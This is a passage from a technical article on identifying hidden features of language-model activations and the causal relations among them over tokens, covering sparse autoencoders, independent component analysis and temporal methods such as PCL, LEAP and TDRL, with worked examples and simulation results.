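# Recovering causal structure among hidden features of neural network activations from temporal data

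## Activations as a time series produced by hidden features

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the network represents it as a vector, called its activation. If x_t is the activation of the token at position t in one fixed layer, then a text of 500 tokens gives a time series x_1, x_2, …, x_500, with position in the text serving as time.

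The individual numbers in an activation vector rarely have a meaning a person could name. Interpretability researchers therefore suppose that hidden features produce the activations, such as a feature for French text or one for month names. If such features exist, they presumably depend on one another. In a court opinion, a feature that responds to "appeals" may raise a feature for "affirmed" some tokens later, and a feature for months will tend to be active at the same token as a feature for full dates. The problem is to recover both the features and these dependencies from the activations alone. Whether this is possible, even with unlimited data, depends on the assumptions made about how the features behave.

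### Features as directions, one token at a time

Researchers usually start by assuming that each feature has a direction, a fixed vector in the space of activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys a model in which the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the current value of its feature. A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs more features than that. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The directions then overlap, so a readout along one of them also picks up any active features whose directions overlap with it.

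The arrangement is useful as long as the features are sparse, meaning that few are nonzero at once. The survey gives an extreme case in which two features share a single dimension. As the two get sparser, a decoder that replaces negative values with zero recovers nearly all the variance of both, while every linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo superposition. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on two small language models of the Pythia family, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 entries. Given an activation x, their SAE computes

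c = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = Wᵀ c

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, c lists the estimated feature values, and each row of W is the direction of one feature. W can have more rows than x has entries. Training adjusts W and b to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute feature values times a constant α, and it drives most of those values to zero. One feature found this way responds only to apostrophes. When Cunningham and colleagues deleted it from the activation, the main effect was that the model predicted a following "s" less strongly.

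Good scores for SAEs deserve some suspicion. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. They also list instability between training runs among the known failures of SAEs.

A more important limitation here is that the loss does not depend on the order of the tokens. The loss above contains only one activation, and the loss for a whole text is the sum over its tokens, so shuffling them would not change it. Common training software does shuffle them. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows what this implies if the sparsity penalty is read as a prior belief about the features. The prior for a text is then a product of identical priors, one per token, so it treats the features at different tokens as independent.

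Real activations are far from independent of one another. In the two language models that Lubana and colleagues examined, a combination of the preceding 500 activations could explain up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Some of this would be expected even if the activations were independent, since 500 vectors span a large subspace and will capture part of almost any vector. But the activations also showed far more structure than an artificial series that the researchers built for comparison.

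### A linear model with relations across and within tokens

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, keep the idea of directions and add the missing relations. Their model has two lines:

x_t = A z_t

z_t = M z_t + Σ_τ B_τ z_(t−τ) + ε_t

The vector z_t holds the feature values at token t. The columns of the mixing matrix A are the feature directions, so the first line is the weighted sum from before. In the second line, B_τ holds the lagged relations across τ tokens. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount that one unit of feature j adds to feature i τ tokens later. M holds the instantaneous relations, which are the corresponding amounts for features at the same token. The innovation ε_t is the part of each feature that neither the past nor the other current features explain. In this model, innovations are independent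 across features and across tokens.

Each set of coefficients defines a graph. The lagged graph has an arrow from feature j at token t−τ to feature i at token t wherever the corresponding entry of B_τ is nonzero, and the instantaneous graph has an arrow from j to i within a token wherever the corresponding entry of M is nonzero. Lagged arrows run forward through the text, so two features can influence each other in turn, and a feature can influence its own later values, without creating a cycle.

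Features within a token have no temporal order, so Song and colleagues assume that the instantaneous graph has no cycles, meaning that following its arrows never leads back to the starting point. One can then number the features so that M is strictly lower triangular, with nonzero entries only below the diagonal, and compute them one after another in that order.

A cycle would also make the coefficients ambiguous. Take two features with

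z_1 = a z_2 + e_1

z_2 = b z_1 + e_2

and solve each equation for the other variable. The result is z_2 = z_1/a − e_1/a and z_1 = z_2/b − e_2/b, again a pair of equations with independent noise, for exactly the same numbers, but with coefficients 1/b and 1/a where a and b stood before. If a is zero, so that there is no cycle, the rewriting would require a division by zero and only the original reading is left. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give this argument in matrix form, and add that acyclicity is sufficient but not strictly necessary. For language models it remains an assumption about the features. Song and colleagues do not derive it from how a network computes, and they concede as well that real networks are nonlinear and defend the linear form as a tractable approximation.

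The second line of the model predates language models. When the variables are observed directly, so that there is no A to undo, it is known as VAR-LiNGAM (the vector autoregressive version of the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model). *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) describes its components, which are lagged matrices, an acyclic instantaneous matrix and non-Gaussian noise. The problem is considerably harder when the features are hidden.

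Two features and three tokens are enough to see the model run. Let both features start at zero and follow

z_t,1 = 0.5 z_(t−1),1 + ε_t,1

z_t,2 = 0.4 z_(t−1),1 + 0.5 z_t,1 + ε_t,2

So B_1 has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0), and M has the rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0). Let A have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), which makes the activation the sum and the difference of the two features. With some arbitrary innovations:

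| Token t | Innovation ε_t | Features z_t | Activation x_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 2.3) | (3.3, −1.3) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.15) | (−0.35, −0.65) |

At the first token, only feature 1 receives an innovation, but feature 2 equals 1 because M adds half of feature 1's value to it at the same token. At the second token, feature 2's value of 2.3 is the sum of 0.4 × 2 from feature 1 at the previous token, 0.5 × 1 from feature 1 at the same token, and an innovation of 1. A researcher observes only the last column and must infer the other columns and the matrices from it.

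### When the data settle the answer

Two versions of the model, with different matrices or different innovation distributions, are observationally equivalent if they give the activations the same distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish them. A model is identifiable if all its observationally equivalent versions agree on the quantity of interest. Identifiability is a property of the model and does not depend on the estimation method.

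Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate the failure with a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a million tosses would give a precise estimate of that ratio but would not determine μ or σ separately.

Models with hidden features always have some harmless ambiguity. Doubling feature 1 and halving the first column of A leaves the activation unchanged, as does renumbering the features together with their columns. Definitions of identifiability therefore allow for these changes. Song and colleagues, for example, require any equivalent mixing matrix to have the form Â = A P D, where the permutation matrix P reorders the columns of A and the diagonal matrix D rescales them.

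This is the linear case of component-wise identifiability, in which each true feature matches exactly one estimated feature. In nonlinear models, the estimate may be a function of that true feature alone, such as its cube.

A weaker guarantee would let each estimated feature be a blend of all the true ones. A linear formula could still recover every true feature exactly from these blends. But an arrow between two blends has no useful meaning, so component-wise recovery is needed before discussing relations between features. Even component-wise recovery leaves the scale of each feature undetermined. If the estimated features are z_i/d_i, the coefficient from feature j to feature i is multiplied by d_j/d_i. Rescaling can therefore change the size of a coefficient but not whether the edge exists, because a zero coefficient stays zero.

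### The rotation problem and independent component analysis

Not all ambiguity is harmless. Forget time for the moment and take two independent features, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Rotate them by an angle θ:

y_1 = cos θ · z_1 − sin θ · z_2

y_2 = sin θ · z_1 + cos θ · z_2

or y = U z for short, where U is the 2×2 matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). At 45 degrees this gives y_1 = (z_1 − z_2)/√2 and y_2 = (z_1 + z_2)/√2. Each has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. They are jointly Gaussian, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence. So y_1 and y_2 are again two independent standard Gaussians. Since UᵀU is the identity matrix,

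x = A z = (A Uᵀ)(U z) = (A Uᵀ) y

and the mixing matrix A Uᵀ with the features y explains the activations exactly as well as A with z. If z_1 stood for French text and z_2 for month names, y_1 and y_2 would each be half of one and half of the other, and nothing in the data would count against them. The joint density gives the same result in one step: it is proportional to exp(−½(z_1² + z_2²)), which depends only on the distance from the origin, and rotations preserve distance.

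If the two features are fair coin flips instead of Gaussians, each +1 or −1, the pair (z_1, z_2) falls on the four corners of a square. A 45-degree rotation moves the corners onto the axes, to (√2, 0), (0, √2), (−√2, 0) and (0, −√2). The new coordinates y_1 and y_2 are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because y_2 must be 0 whenever y_1 is √2. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, uses the same diamond of points to distinguish uncorrelated from independent variables. Requiring independent features therefore rules out this rotation, which it could not do in the Gaussian case.

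The coin flips are no special accident. If two variables are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of the first plus a function of the second, so its mixed derivative ∂²/∂y_1∂y_2 is zero everywhere. For the rotated features, with smooth densities p_1 and p_2 for the original ones, that derivative comes to

cos θ sin θ · [ (log p_1)″(z_1) − (log p_2)″(z_2) ]

If both features are standard Gaussians, both second derivatives equal −1, so the bracket vanishes and every angle passes the test. In general, because z_1 and z_2 vary separately, the bracket can vanish everywhere only if both second derivatives equal the same constant, and only Gaussian densities have constant second derivatives here. So if at least one feature is non-Gaussian, cos θ sin θ must be zero. The rotation is then a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the features or flips their signs. Hyvärinen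 and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for any number of features.

Considering only rotations loses very little. Hyvärinen explains that after whitening, which transforms the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, the unknown mixing matrix must be orthogonal, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the family of methods that use this fact. It assumes that the features are independent and that at most one is Gaussian. The basic version also assumes that A is square and invertible. The algorithm looks for linear combinations of the data that are as far from Gaussian as possible. This approach is based on the central limit theorem. Loosely speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian combinations should each contain a single feature. An invertible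 A rules out superposition, so the basic theorem covers fewer features than people usually hope to extract from a language model.

In the temporal model the features depend on one another, so ICA does not apply directly to z_t. The innovations are independent, but they reach the activation through the matrix A(I − M)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Because A and M enter through this product, further ambiguities arise, and the shape of the innovations' distribution therefore matters. Song and colleagues use a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, instead of the Gaussian used in earlier work on temporal models, citing the rotation problem. For linear mixtures, Hyvärinen and colleagues list correlation across time and changes in variance over time as alternatives to non-Gaussianity.

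### Jacobians and Markov networks

The theory describes dependence between variables with two further tools, and a chain of three features shows how they differ. Song and colleagues use such a chain in their smallest simulation: within a token, feature 1 adds 0.2 times its value to feature 2, and feature 2 adds 0.2 times its value to feature 3. If one leaves out the influence of the past, the innovations are

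ε_1 = z_1

ε_2 = z_2 − 0.2 z_1

ε_3 = z_3 − 0.2 z_2

The Jacobian of a map is the matrix of its partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. For this map from features to innovations, the Jacobian is I − M, with rows (1, 0, 0), (−0.2, 1, 0) and (0, −0.2, 1). Each nonzero entry off the diagonal corresponds to an edge of the instantaneous graph, and the entry's position gives the edge's direction.

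The Jacobian is constant in a linear model but varies from point to point in a nonlinear one. Suppose the second line were ε_2 = z_2 − z_1². The entry for feature 1 would be −2 z_1, which is zero when z_1 is zero even though feature 2 depends on feature 1. An estimator that infers edges from the Jacobian therefore has to evaluate it at many points, which takes a lot of computation.

A Markov network is an undirected graph. It leaves two variables unconnected if they are independent given all the others. In the chain, the joint density is the product

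p_1(z_1) · p_2(z_2 − 0.2 z_1) · p_3(z_3 − 0.2 z_2)

and no factor contains both z_1 and z_3. Given z_2, feature 1 carries no further information about feature 3. The network therefore has the lines 1–2 and 2–3 and no line 1–3, although features 1 and 3 are correlated if one ignores feature 2.

If we reverse the second arrow, features 1 and 3 both influence feature 2. The factor for feature 2 becomes p_2(z_2 − 0.2 z_1 − 0.2 z_3), which contains all three variables. If we know the value of feature 2, a high value of feature 1 makes a high value of feature 3 less necessary to explain it. The Markov network therefore gains a line between features 1 and 3, even though neither influences the other.

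A line in a Markov network is thus weaker evidence than an arrow. The network alone also cannot give the direction, since the chains 1 → 2 → 3 and 3 → 2 → 1 have the same network. Markov networks are useful in proofs because, for smooth and positive densities, a missing line means that a mixed derivative of the joint log-density is zero. The rotation argument used the same derivative.

### Scoring an estimate with the mean correlation coefficient

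In a simulation, the true features are known, so the estimated features can be compared with them. The standard score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) defines as the average absolute correlation between matched true and estimated features. The matching is the one-to-one pairing with the highest total absolute correlation. Suppose true feature 1 has absolute correlations of 0.10 and 0.95 with estimated features 1 and 2, and true feature 2 has 0.90 and 0.20. The best matching pairs true feature 1 with estimated feature 2 and true feature 2 with estimated feature 1, so the MCC is (0.95 + 0.90)/2 = 0.925. The score does not depend on the arbitrary order of the estimated features or on their scale. With rank correlation, it is also unaffected by a monotonic distortion of each feature.

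*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses a looser version for interpretability, where the estimated features far outnumber the known concepts. For each concept, it picks the feature that correlates best with it on training data, so two concepts may share a feature. It then averages the correlations between the concepts and their chosen features on test data in which the concepts are unrelated to each other.

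A high MCC can occur even when the estimated features are wrong. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the metric on hand-constructed representations, for which the right answer was known. When the true features were strongly correlated, a representation that mixed them still scored up to 0.97. Features of a text influence one another by assumption, so this failure is a real risk here. MCC can also be misleadingly high when there are few samples. With m features and n samples, estimated features that are pure noise reach an MCC on the order of √(2 log m / n), which is 0.4 for 3,000 features and 100 samples.

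The MCC does not measure whether the edges are correct, because it is computed without M or B_τ. For example, the two features with an instantaneous coefficient of 0.5 could have no lagged relations and innovations of variance 1. The estimate ẑ_1 = z_1 and ẑ_2 = z_2 − 0.5 z_1 would then reproduce the activations perfectly with an adjusted mixing matrix. Its two features are independent, so it contains no instantaneous edge, but the correlation between ẑ_2 and z_2 is still 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, and the MCC is about 0.95.

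The score is even higher when the edges are weaker. In the three-feature chain with coefficients of 0.2, the same kind of estimate misses both instantaneous edges and still scores about 0.99. Song and colleagues also plotted their estimated B and M beside the true matrices in that simulation, and that plot is better evidence than the score of whether the edges were recovered.

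## Identifying nonlinear features from lagged dependence alone

With a linear mixing map, two independent features can be distinguished from their rotations as long as one of them is non-Gaussian. This no longer holds if the map can be nonlinear. Ignoring time, the model is x = g(z), where g is any smooth invertible function and the features z are independent. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes a 1999 result by Hyvärinen and Pajunen showing that any data with a positive density can be written as a function of independent features, whatever produced the data.

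The construction goes back to Darmois. In two dimensions it is

y_1 = F(x_1)

y_2 = F(x_2 | x_1)

Here F(x_1) is the fraction of the data with a first coordinate below x_1. F(x_2 | x_1) is the corresponding fraction for the second coordinate, counted only among data with that value of x_1. So y_1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and y_2 is too, whatever the value of x_1, which makes the two independent. But y_1 depends only on x_1, which is usually a mixture of all the true features.

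Infinitely many further solutions follow. The points (y_1, y_2) are spread uniformly over the unit square. Within the largest disc that fits in the square, we can rotate each point about the centre by an angle that shrinks smoothly to zero towards the rim. This preserves area, so the points remain uniform over the square and the new coordinates are again independent. Every choice of angles gives another set of "features". Assuming the features are non-Gaussian does not help, because a nonlinear map can turn any continuous distribution into any other.

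One way to make the features identifiable is to restrict g. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) derives component-wise identifiability from assumptions about the mixing alone. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* mentions another restriction, that the columns of g's Jacobian be orthogonal, which excludes the Darmois solutions. The methods below leave g general and get the missing information from the order of the data.

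### What the past adds

Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed two early methods of this kind. Time-contrastive learning (TCL, 2016) cuts the series into segments and trains a classifier to recognise the segment from a single observation. It relies on the variances of the features differing between segments. Permutation-contrastive learning (PCL, 2017) trains a classifier to distinguish real neighbours (x_t, x_(t−1)) from pairs in which the second member comes from a random time. The best possible classifier for the second task computes

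log p(x_t, x_(t−1)) − log p(x_t) − log p(x_(t−1))

Rewriting the log density ratio in terms of the features adds the same Jacobian terms to the joint density and to the two separate densities, so they cancel. If each feature evolves independently of the others, the log-ratio is a sum with one term per feature. PCL therefore uses a classifier of the same form, where each term receives one output of an encoder at the two times. To match the best classifier, the encoder has to separate the features. *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a classifier of this form as an additional task for an agent.

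*Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) gives the common principle that the features are independent given some observed auxiliary variable, such as the segment label or the previous observation. A valid solution must keep the features independent for every value of that variable. A nonlinear mixing of the features that keeps them independent for one value will usually make them dependent for another.

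TCL and PCL both assume that the features do not influence one another. In the linear notation, every B_τ would be diagonal, so there would be no relations between features to find.

### Features that influence one another over time

Two later methods drop this assumption. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data*, introduced LEAP, and Yao, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning*, introduced TDRL. Their common model, here with a single lag, is

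x_t = g(z_t)

z_t,i = f_i(z_(t−1), ε_t,i)

The function f_i may combine the past features and the innovation in any way. Because the innovations are independent, the features at one time are independent given the past:

p(z_t | z_(t−1)) = p(z_t,1 | z_(t−1)) · … · p(z_t,n | z_(t−1))

This excludes instantaneous relations, a restriction that a later method called IDOL removes. The map g must also be invertible, as in basic ICA.

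LEAP proves two theorems. The first requires 2n + 1 labelled regimes for n features, or 6,001 regimes for 3,000 features. Regimes are stretches of data that differ in the distributions of the innovations but share the same functions f_i. The second theorem requires no regimes, but it assumes linear transitions with at least one invertible B_τ, and innovations whose density is proportional to exp(−λ|ε|^α) with α < 2, such as the Laplace distribution (α = 1). TDRL's main theorem requires neither regimes nor a fixed functional form, only a single stationary process in which the past affects the present in a sufficiently rich way.

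### The proof

Suppose another model also fits the data, with features ẑ_t that are likewise independent given their past. Both models have invertible mixing maps, so z_t = h(ẑ_t) for some function h. Let H be the Jacobian of h, with entries H_ki = ∂z_t,k/∂ẑ_t,i. The features match one to one if each row of H has exactly one nonzero entry.

Write η_k for log p(z_t,k | z_(t−1)). The rule for changing variables in a density gives

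log p(ẑ_t | ẑ_(t−1)) = Σ_k η_k + log |det H|

Since the alternative features are independent given the past, the mixed derivative of the left side with respect to ẑ_t,i and ẑ_t,j is zero whenever i and j differ, as in the linear rotation argument. By the chain rule,

Σ_k [ η_k″ · H_ki H_kj + η_k′ · ∂H_ki/∂ẑ_t,j ] + ∂² log |det H| / ∂ẑ_t,i ∂ẑ_t,j = 0

where the primes stand for derivatives with respect to z_t,k.

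So far this is the test that the swirl passes. The past now makes the difference. H depends only on the present features, so differentiating once more, with respect to a past feature z_(t−1),l, removes the last term:

Σ_k [ (∂η_k″/∂z_(t−1),l) · H_ki H_kj + (∂η_k′/∂z_(t−1),l) · ∂H_ki/∂ẑ_t,j ] = 0

For a fixed present and a given pair i, j, the equation is linear in 2n unknowns: the n products H_ki H_kj and the n derivatives ∂H_ki/∂ẑ_t,j. Each past feature and each possible value of the past gives another equation in the same unknowns, with different coefficients.

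Sufficient variability means that the system's only solution sets all the unknowns to zero. Equivalently, the 2n coefficients, taken as vector functions of the past, are linearly independent. Every product H_ki H_kj is then zero, so no row of H can have two nonzero entries. Since H is invertible, no row can be all zeros either. Each true feature is therefore a function of exactly one alternative feature.

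The proof of LEAP's first theorem is similar, but it uses differences between regimes instead of the derivative with respect to the past. In both cases, the features determine the lagged graph if there are no hidden common causes. This is because the conditional independences among the features determine the lagged arrows, and transforming each feature separately does not change those independences.

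### Gaussian innovations with fixed and changing variance

Take a linear process in which both innovations are standard Gaussian:

z_t,1 = 0.5 z_(t−1),1 + ε_t,1

z_t,2 = 0.3 z_(t−1),1 + 0.1 z_(t−1),2 + ε_t,2

Given the past, the log-density of each feature is −½(z_t,k − q_k)² plus a constant, where q_k is the value predicted from the past. Its second derivative η_k″ is −1 for every past, so the products H_ki H_kj all have coefficient zero and the system does not restrict them.

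The features really are ambiguous in this case. Define

y_t,1 = 0.8 z_t,1 + 0.6 z_t,2

y_t,2 = −0.6 z_t,1 + 0.8 z_t,2

which is a rotation, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Substitution gives

y_t,1 = 0.5 y_(t−1),1 − 0.3 y_(t−1),2 + an innovation

y_t,2 = 0.1 y_(t−1),2 + an innovation

and the new innovations are again independent standard Gaussians. A different mixing map absorbs the rotation, so the data are the same. In the first version feature 1 influences feature 2, and in the second version feature 2 influences feature 1. Yao and colleagues prove that such rotations exist for any number of features, even if the past predicts the present nonlinearly.

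They also describe PCL as a special case of their theorem, which seems too strong. Their theorem excludes one of the two forms that PCL allows, in which each feature has Gaussian innovations of fixed variance around a nonlinear function of its own past. PCL can handle this case because it assumes there are no arrows between features, and a rotation would generally create some. A model that allows such arrows can't rule out the rotation this way.

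Now let the past determine the variance v_k of each innovation as well. The second derivative becomes −1/v_k, which changes with the past, so the products have nonzero coefficients. One can also see directly why the rotation fails. Given the past, the covariance of y_t,1 and y_t,2 is

0.48 · (v_2 − v_1)

If both variances are 1, the covariance of the rotated features is zero. If some pasts raise v_2 to 4 and leave v_1 at 1, the covariance after those pasts is 1.44, so the rotated features are no longer independent given the past. Ruling out the rotation therefore requires some pasts to scale the two variances by different factors. If the past always scaled both by the same factor, the covariance would stay at zero.

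TDRL's theorem does not cover Laplace innovations, because the logarithm of a Laplace density consists of two straight lines that meet at the peak, so all the derivatives in the condition are zero away from the peak. Its corollary for linear processes also excludes them, since it requires densities proportional to exp(−λ|ε|^β) with β above 2 and different from 3, which have lighter tails than a Gaussian. For linear transitions with Laplace innovations, such as those in the language-model work of Song and colleagues, the relevant result is LEAP's second theorem, which applies only if there are no instantaneous relations.

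### Using the sparsity of the lagged graph

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, start from Gaussian innovations of fixed variance, the case that fails above. They expect blended features to need more arrows than the true ones, so they choose the model with the sparsest lagged graph among those that fit the data.

The first step reduces the nonlinear ambiguity to a linear one. Let μ(a) be the expected value of z_t after the past a, and let all the variances be 1. For two pasts a and b,

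log p(z_t | a) − log p(z_t | b) = (μ(a) − μ(b)) · z_t + constant

An alternative model of the same Gaussian form gives the same difference in terms of ẑ_t, because the Jacobian terms cancel again. Each pair of pasts therefore gives one linear equation between z_t and ẑ_t. If n pairs have linearly independent differences μ(a) − μ(b), solving the equations gives z_t = L ẑ_t + constant, where L is an invertible matrix. This condition on the pasts is a kind of variability condition, since it requires that the expected values not all lie in a lower-dimensional flat subspace. The theorem also covers other exponential-family distributions, and the model allows for Gaussian noise in the observations.

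The features may still be linear blends, and the second step uses sparsity to rule these out. In the example above, a rotation by 45 degrees gives a matrix of lagged coefficients with rows (0.15, 0.05) and (0.35, 0.45). That makes four arrows where the original has three, counting the arrows from a feature to itself, so a sparsity penalty would reject it. But the rotation with 0.8 and 0.6 also has three arrows, so sparsity cannot distinguish it from the original.

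For this reason Lachapelle and colleagues also require the strengths of the lagged relations to vary with the past values of the features. The Jacobian of the transition function contains the effect of each past feature on each present one, and its values must span all matrices that have zeros wherever the true graph has no arrow. In the example, the three coefficients 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 would have to vary separately. The rotation that keeps the number of arrows at three depends on the ratio 0.3/(0.5 − 0.1), so once this ratio changes, no single rotation works for all past values. A linear process does not meet the requirement because its Jacobian is constant.

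There are two further assumptions. First, the learned graph may not have more arrows than the true graph, which the penalty is meant to ensure. Second, the true graph must satisfy a graphical criterion: for each feature, there are some sets of parents and some sets of children whose only common member is that feature. This criterion holds if every feature influences its own next value and no two features influence each other in both directions.

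Compared with TDRL, this approach lets the innovations keep a fixed Gaussian shape, but it assumes transitions with changing strengths and a graph of a suitable form. Lachapelle and colleagues simulated 10 features, which a random neural network mixed into 20 observed variables. With a suitable penalty, their method had a clearly higher MCC than the baselines, and without the penalty it performed about the same as they did. Linear regression on the features learned by most baselines predicted the true features well, but these baselines had a low MCC, as expected if they had learned linear blends of the true features. The researchers then violated the assumptions one at a time. The penalty still improved the MCC, though by less, on all of these datasets except the one in which the lagged relations did not vary enough. This suggests that the method needs changing strengths in practice as well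 as in theory.

An agent's observed actions can also identify the features, even without any dependence over time, if each action affects only a few features and different actions affect different ones. Plain text has no obvious counterpart to such actions, unless a researcher intervenes on the network.

### Simulations, video and motion capture

To fit TDRL, Yao and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes each observation as a probability distribution over features and then decodes it. Another network computes the innovations from the estimated features and their past. The training loss assumes these innovations are independent, so it penalizes features that remain dependent given the past. The method does not need a sparse graph, and they prune weak arrows afterwards only to draw the result.

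The simulations cover three settings, all with two lags and a random three-layer neural network as the mixing map. In the first, the transitions are fixed and the past changes the size of the innovations. The second uses additive Gaussian innovations, the unidentifiable form, but the transitions differ across 20 labelled segments of 7,500 samples each. The third combines six features with fixed transitions, two with changing transitions, and one whose distribution depends only on the segment. The table gives the average MCC over three random seeds. The Kalman VAE and DVBF (deep variational Bayes filters) are neural time-series models without such an identifiability theorem.

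| Setting | Features | TDRL | Kalman VAE | DVBF | PCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transitions | 8 | 0.954 | 0.832 | 0.778 | 0.516 |
| Changing transitions | 8 | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.648 | 0.599 |
| Mixture of types | 9 | 0.993 | 0.632 | 0.678 | 0.564 |

LEAP, which models changes in the innovations but not in the transitions, scored 0.726 and 0.657 in the second and third settings. PCL's low scores fit its assumption that the features do not influence one another. The Kalman VAE scored 0.832, so a method can score this high without a theorem to support it.

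The first setting may not meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers multiplied the innovations by "the average value of all the time-lagged latent variables". If this is a single average for all eight features, the past scales every variance by the same factor. Rotations of the features could then not be ruled out, and something other than the theorem would have to explain the score of 0.954, perhaps a bias of the network or its training toward certain solutions. If each feature has its own average over the two lags, the variances change separately, as the theorem requires.

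To test LEAP, Yao and colleagues also simulated eight features with two lags and added the method's components one at a time. With nonlinear transitions, an autoencoder that ignores time had an MCC of 0.446. Adding a learned transition model raised it to 0.721, giving each regime its own innovation distribution raised it to 0.939, and penalising dependent innovations raised it to 0.983. With linear transitions, the full method reached 0.978. In a nonlinear simulation, the estimated graph still differed from the true one by five edges.

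Their tests with violated assumptions are more informative for language models. Instantaneous relations clearly distorted the results, as did Gaussian innovations in the linear version. Having too few regimes was less harmful. The theorem requires 17 regimes for eight features, but 15 did almost as well as 20. Low-rank lagged matrices led to partial recovery. In the extreme case, where two features follow the same combination of their past values, LEAP can recover that combination but not the two features.

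The video test for TDRL used a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it, where the two true features are the cart's position and the pole's angle. Combining six values of gravity with two actions, pushing left or right, gave 12 segments with known labels. TDRL was given eight features and two lags. The paper reports a high MCC for position and angle, better than that of the baselines. In a fixed frame, changing one of the two matching features moved the cart, and changing the other tilted the pole. The test does involve nonlinear mixing, because the data are images, but it is small, with only two true features to match to eight estimated ones.

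LEAP used video of balls connected by springs to recover their positions and all the connections, though this system is linear. In recordings of people walking, both methods found three features that looked like pitch, roll and yaw. Pitch and roll depended on each other, but yaw did not depend on either. Nobody knows the true features of these recordings, so the results are plausible but hard to check.

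### Unlabelled regimes and non-invertible mixing

Labelled regimes are easy to obtain in a simulation, but the boundaries may be unknown in a text that switches between prose, quotation and code. *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning under Unknown Nonstationarity* (2023) introduces NCTRL, which assumes that the regimes follow a Markov chain, so the next regime depends only on the current one. NCTRL estimates a transition model for each regime from the observations and then computes the most likely sequence of regimes. *Causal Temporal Representation Learning with Nonstationary Sparse Transition* (2024) replaces the Markov chain with an assumption of sparse transitions. In that paper's simulations, where the regimes departed strongly from a Markov chain, NCTRL had trouble recovering either the regimes or the features.

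More recent work changes other parts of the setting. *TRACE* (2026) handles relations that change gradually instead of switching between regimes. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) uses changes over time to identify relations within a time step as well as lagged ones. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) arranges features in layers. One of its theorems recovers each layer only as a block, which separates the layers but can leave the features within a layer mixed.

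Invertibility is the assumption that matters most for superposition. A smooth map from 3,000 unrestricted features to 512 numbers must send many different feature vectors to the same activation, so the function h in the proof does not exist. Earlier activations could still help tell these vectors apart, since the features depend on their past. CaRiNG (2024) addresses temporal models with non-invertible mixing. *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry* (2026) also does, but for features that consist of events in continuous time, which is quite different from a text with one activation per token.

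## Adding instantaneous dependence between features

TDRL's proof assumes that the features at one token are independent given the past. If features can influence one another within a token, this is false even for the true features. Suppose feature 1 influences feature 2. Then

log p(z_t | z_(t−1)) = log p(z_t,1 | z_(t−1)) + log p(z_t,2 | z_t,1, z_(t−1))

The last term contains both features, so the mixed derivative with respect to z_t,1 and z_t,2 is generally not zero. The proof excluded alternative features by requiring that derivative to be zero, but here the same requirement would exclude the true features. A method that still requires a zero derivative will find other features. For example, if feature 2 is a function of feature 1 plus a contribution from the past and the innovation, the method can return that contribution alone as "feature 2" and report no instantaneous relation.

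Dropping the requirement without adding another restriction does not work either, because any invertible blend of the features would then fit the data.

Instantaneous relations often result from slow measurement. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues point out in *Causal Representation Learning for Instantaneous and Temporal Effects in Interactive Systems* (2023) that if influences act faster than the camera takes frames, cause and effect appear in the same frame. A layer of a language model has only one activation per token, so any dependence that arises while the network computes that activation will also look instantaneous.

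### Known interventions and grouped observations

iCITRIS, a method by Lippe and colleagues, uses interventions, in which someone sets a feature from outside. The data must include a label for each time step listing the targeted features. The interventions must also be perfect, so that a targeted feature no longer depends on other features at the same time step. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) gives the example of a light switch and a bulb. Flicking the switch changes both at once, but setting the bulb directly leaves the switch as it was. This difference separates the two variables and shows which one influences the other. The method's guarantee covers only the part of each variable that responds to interventions.

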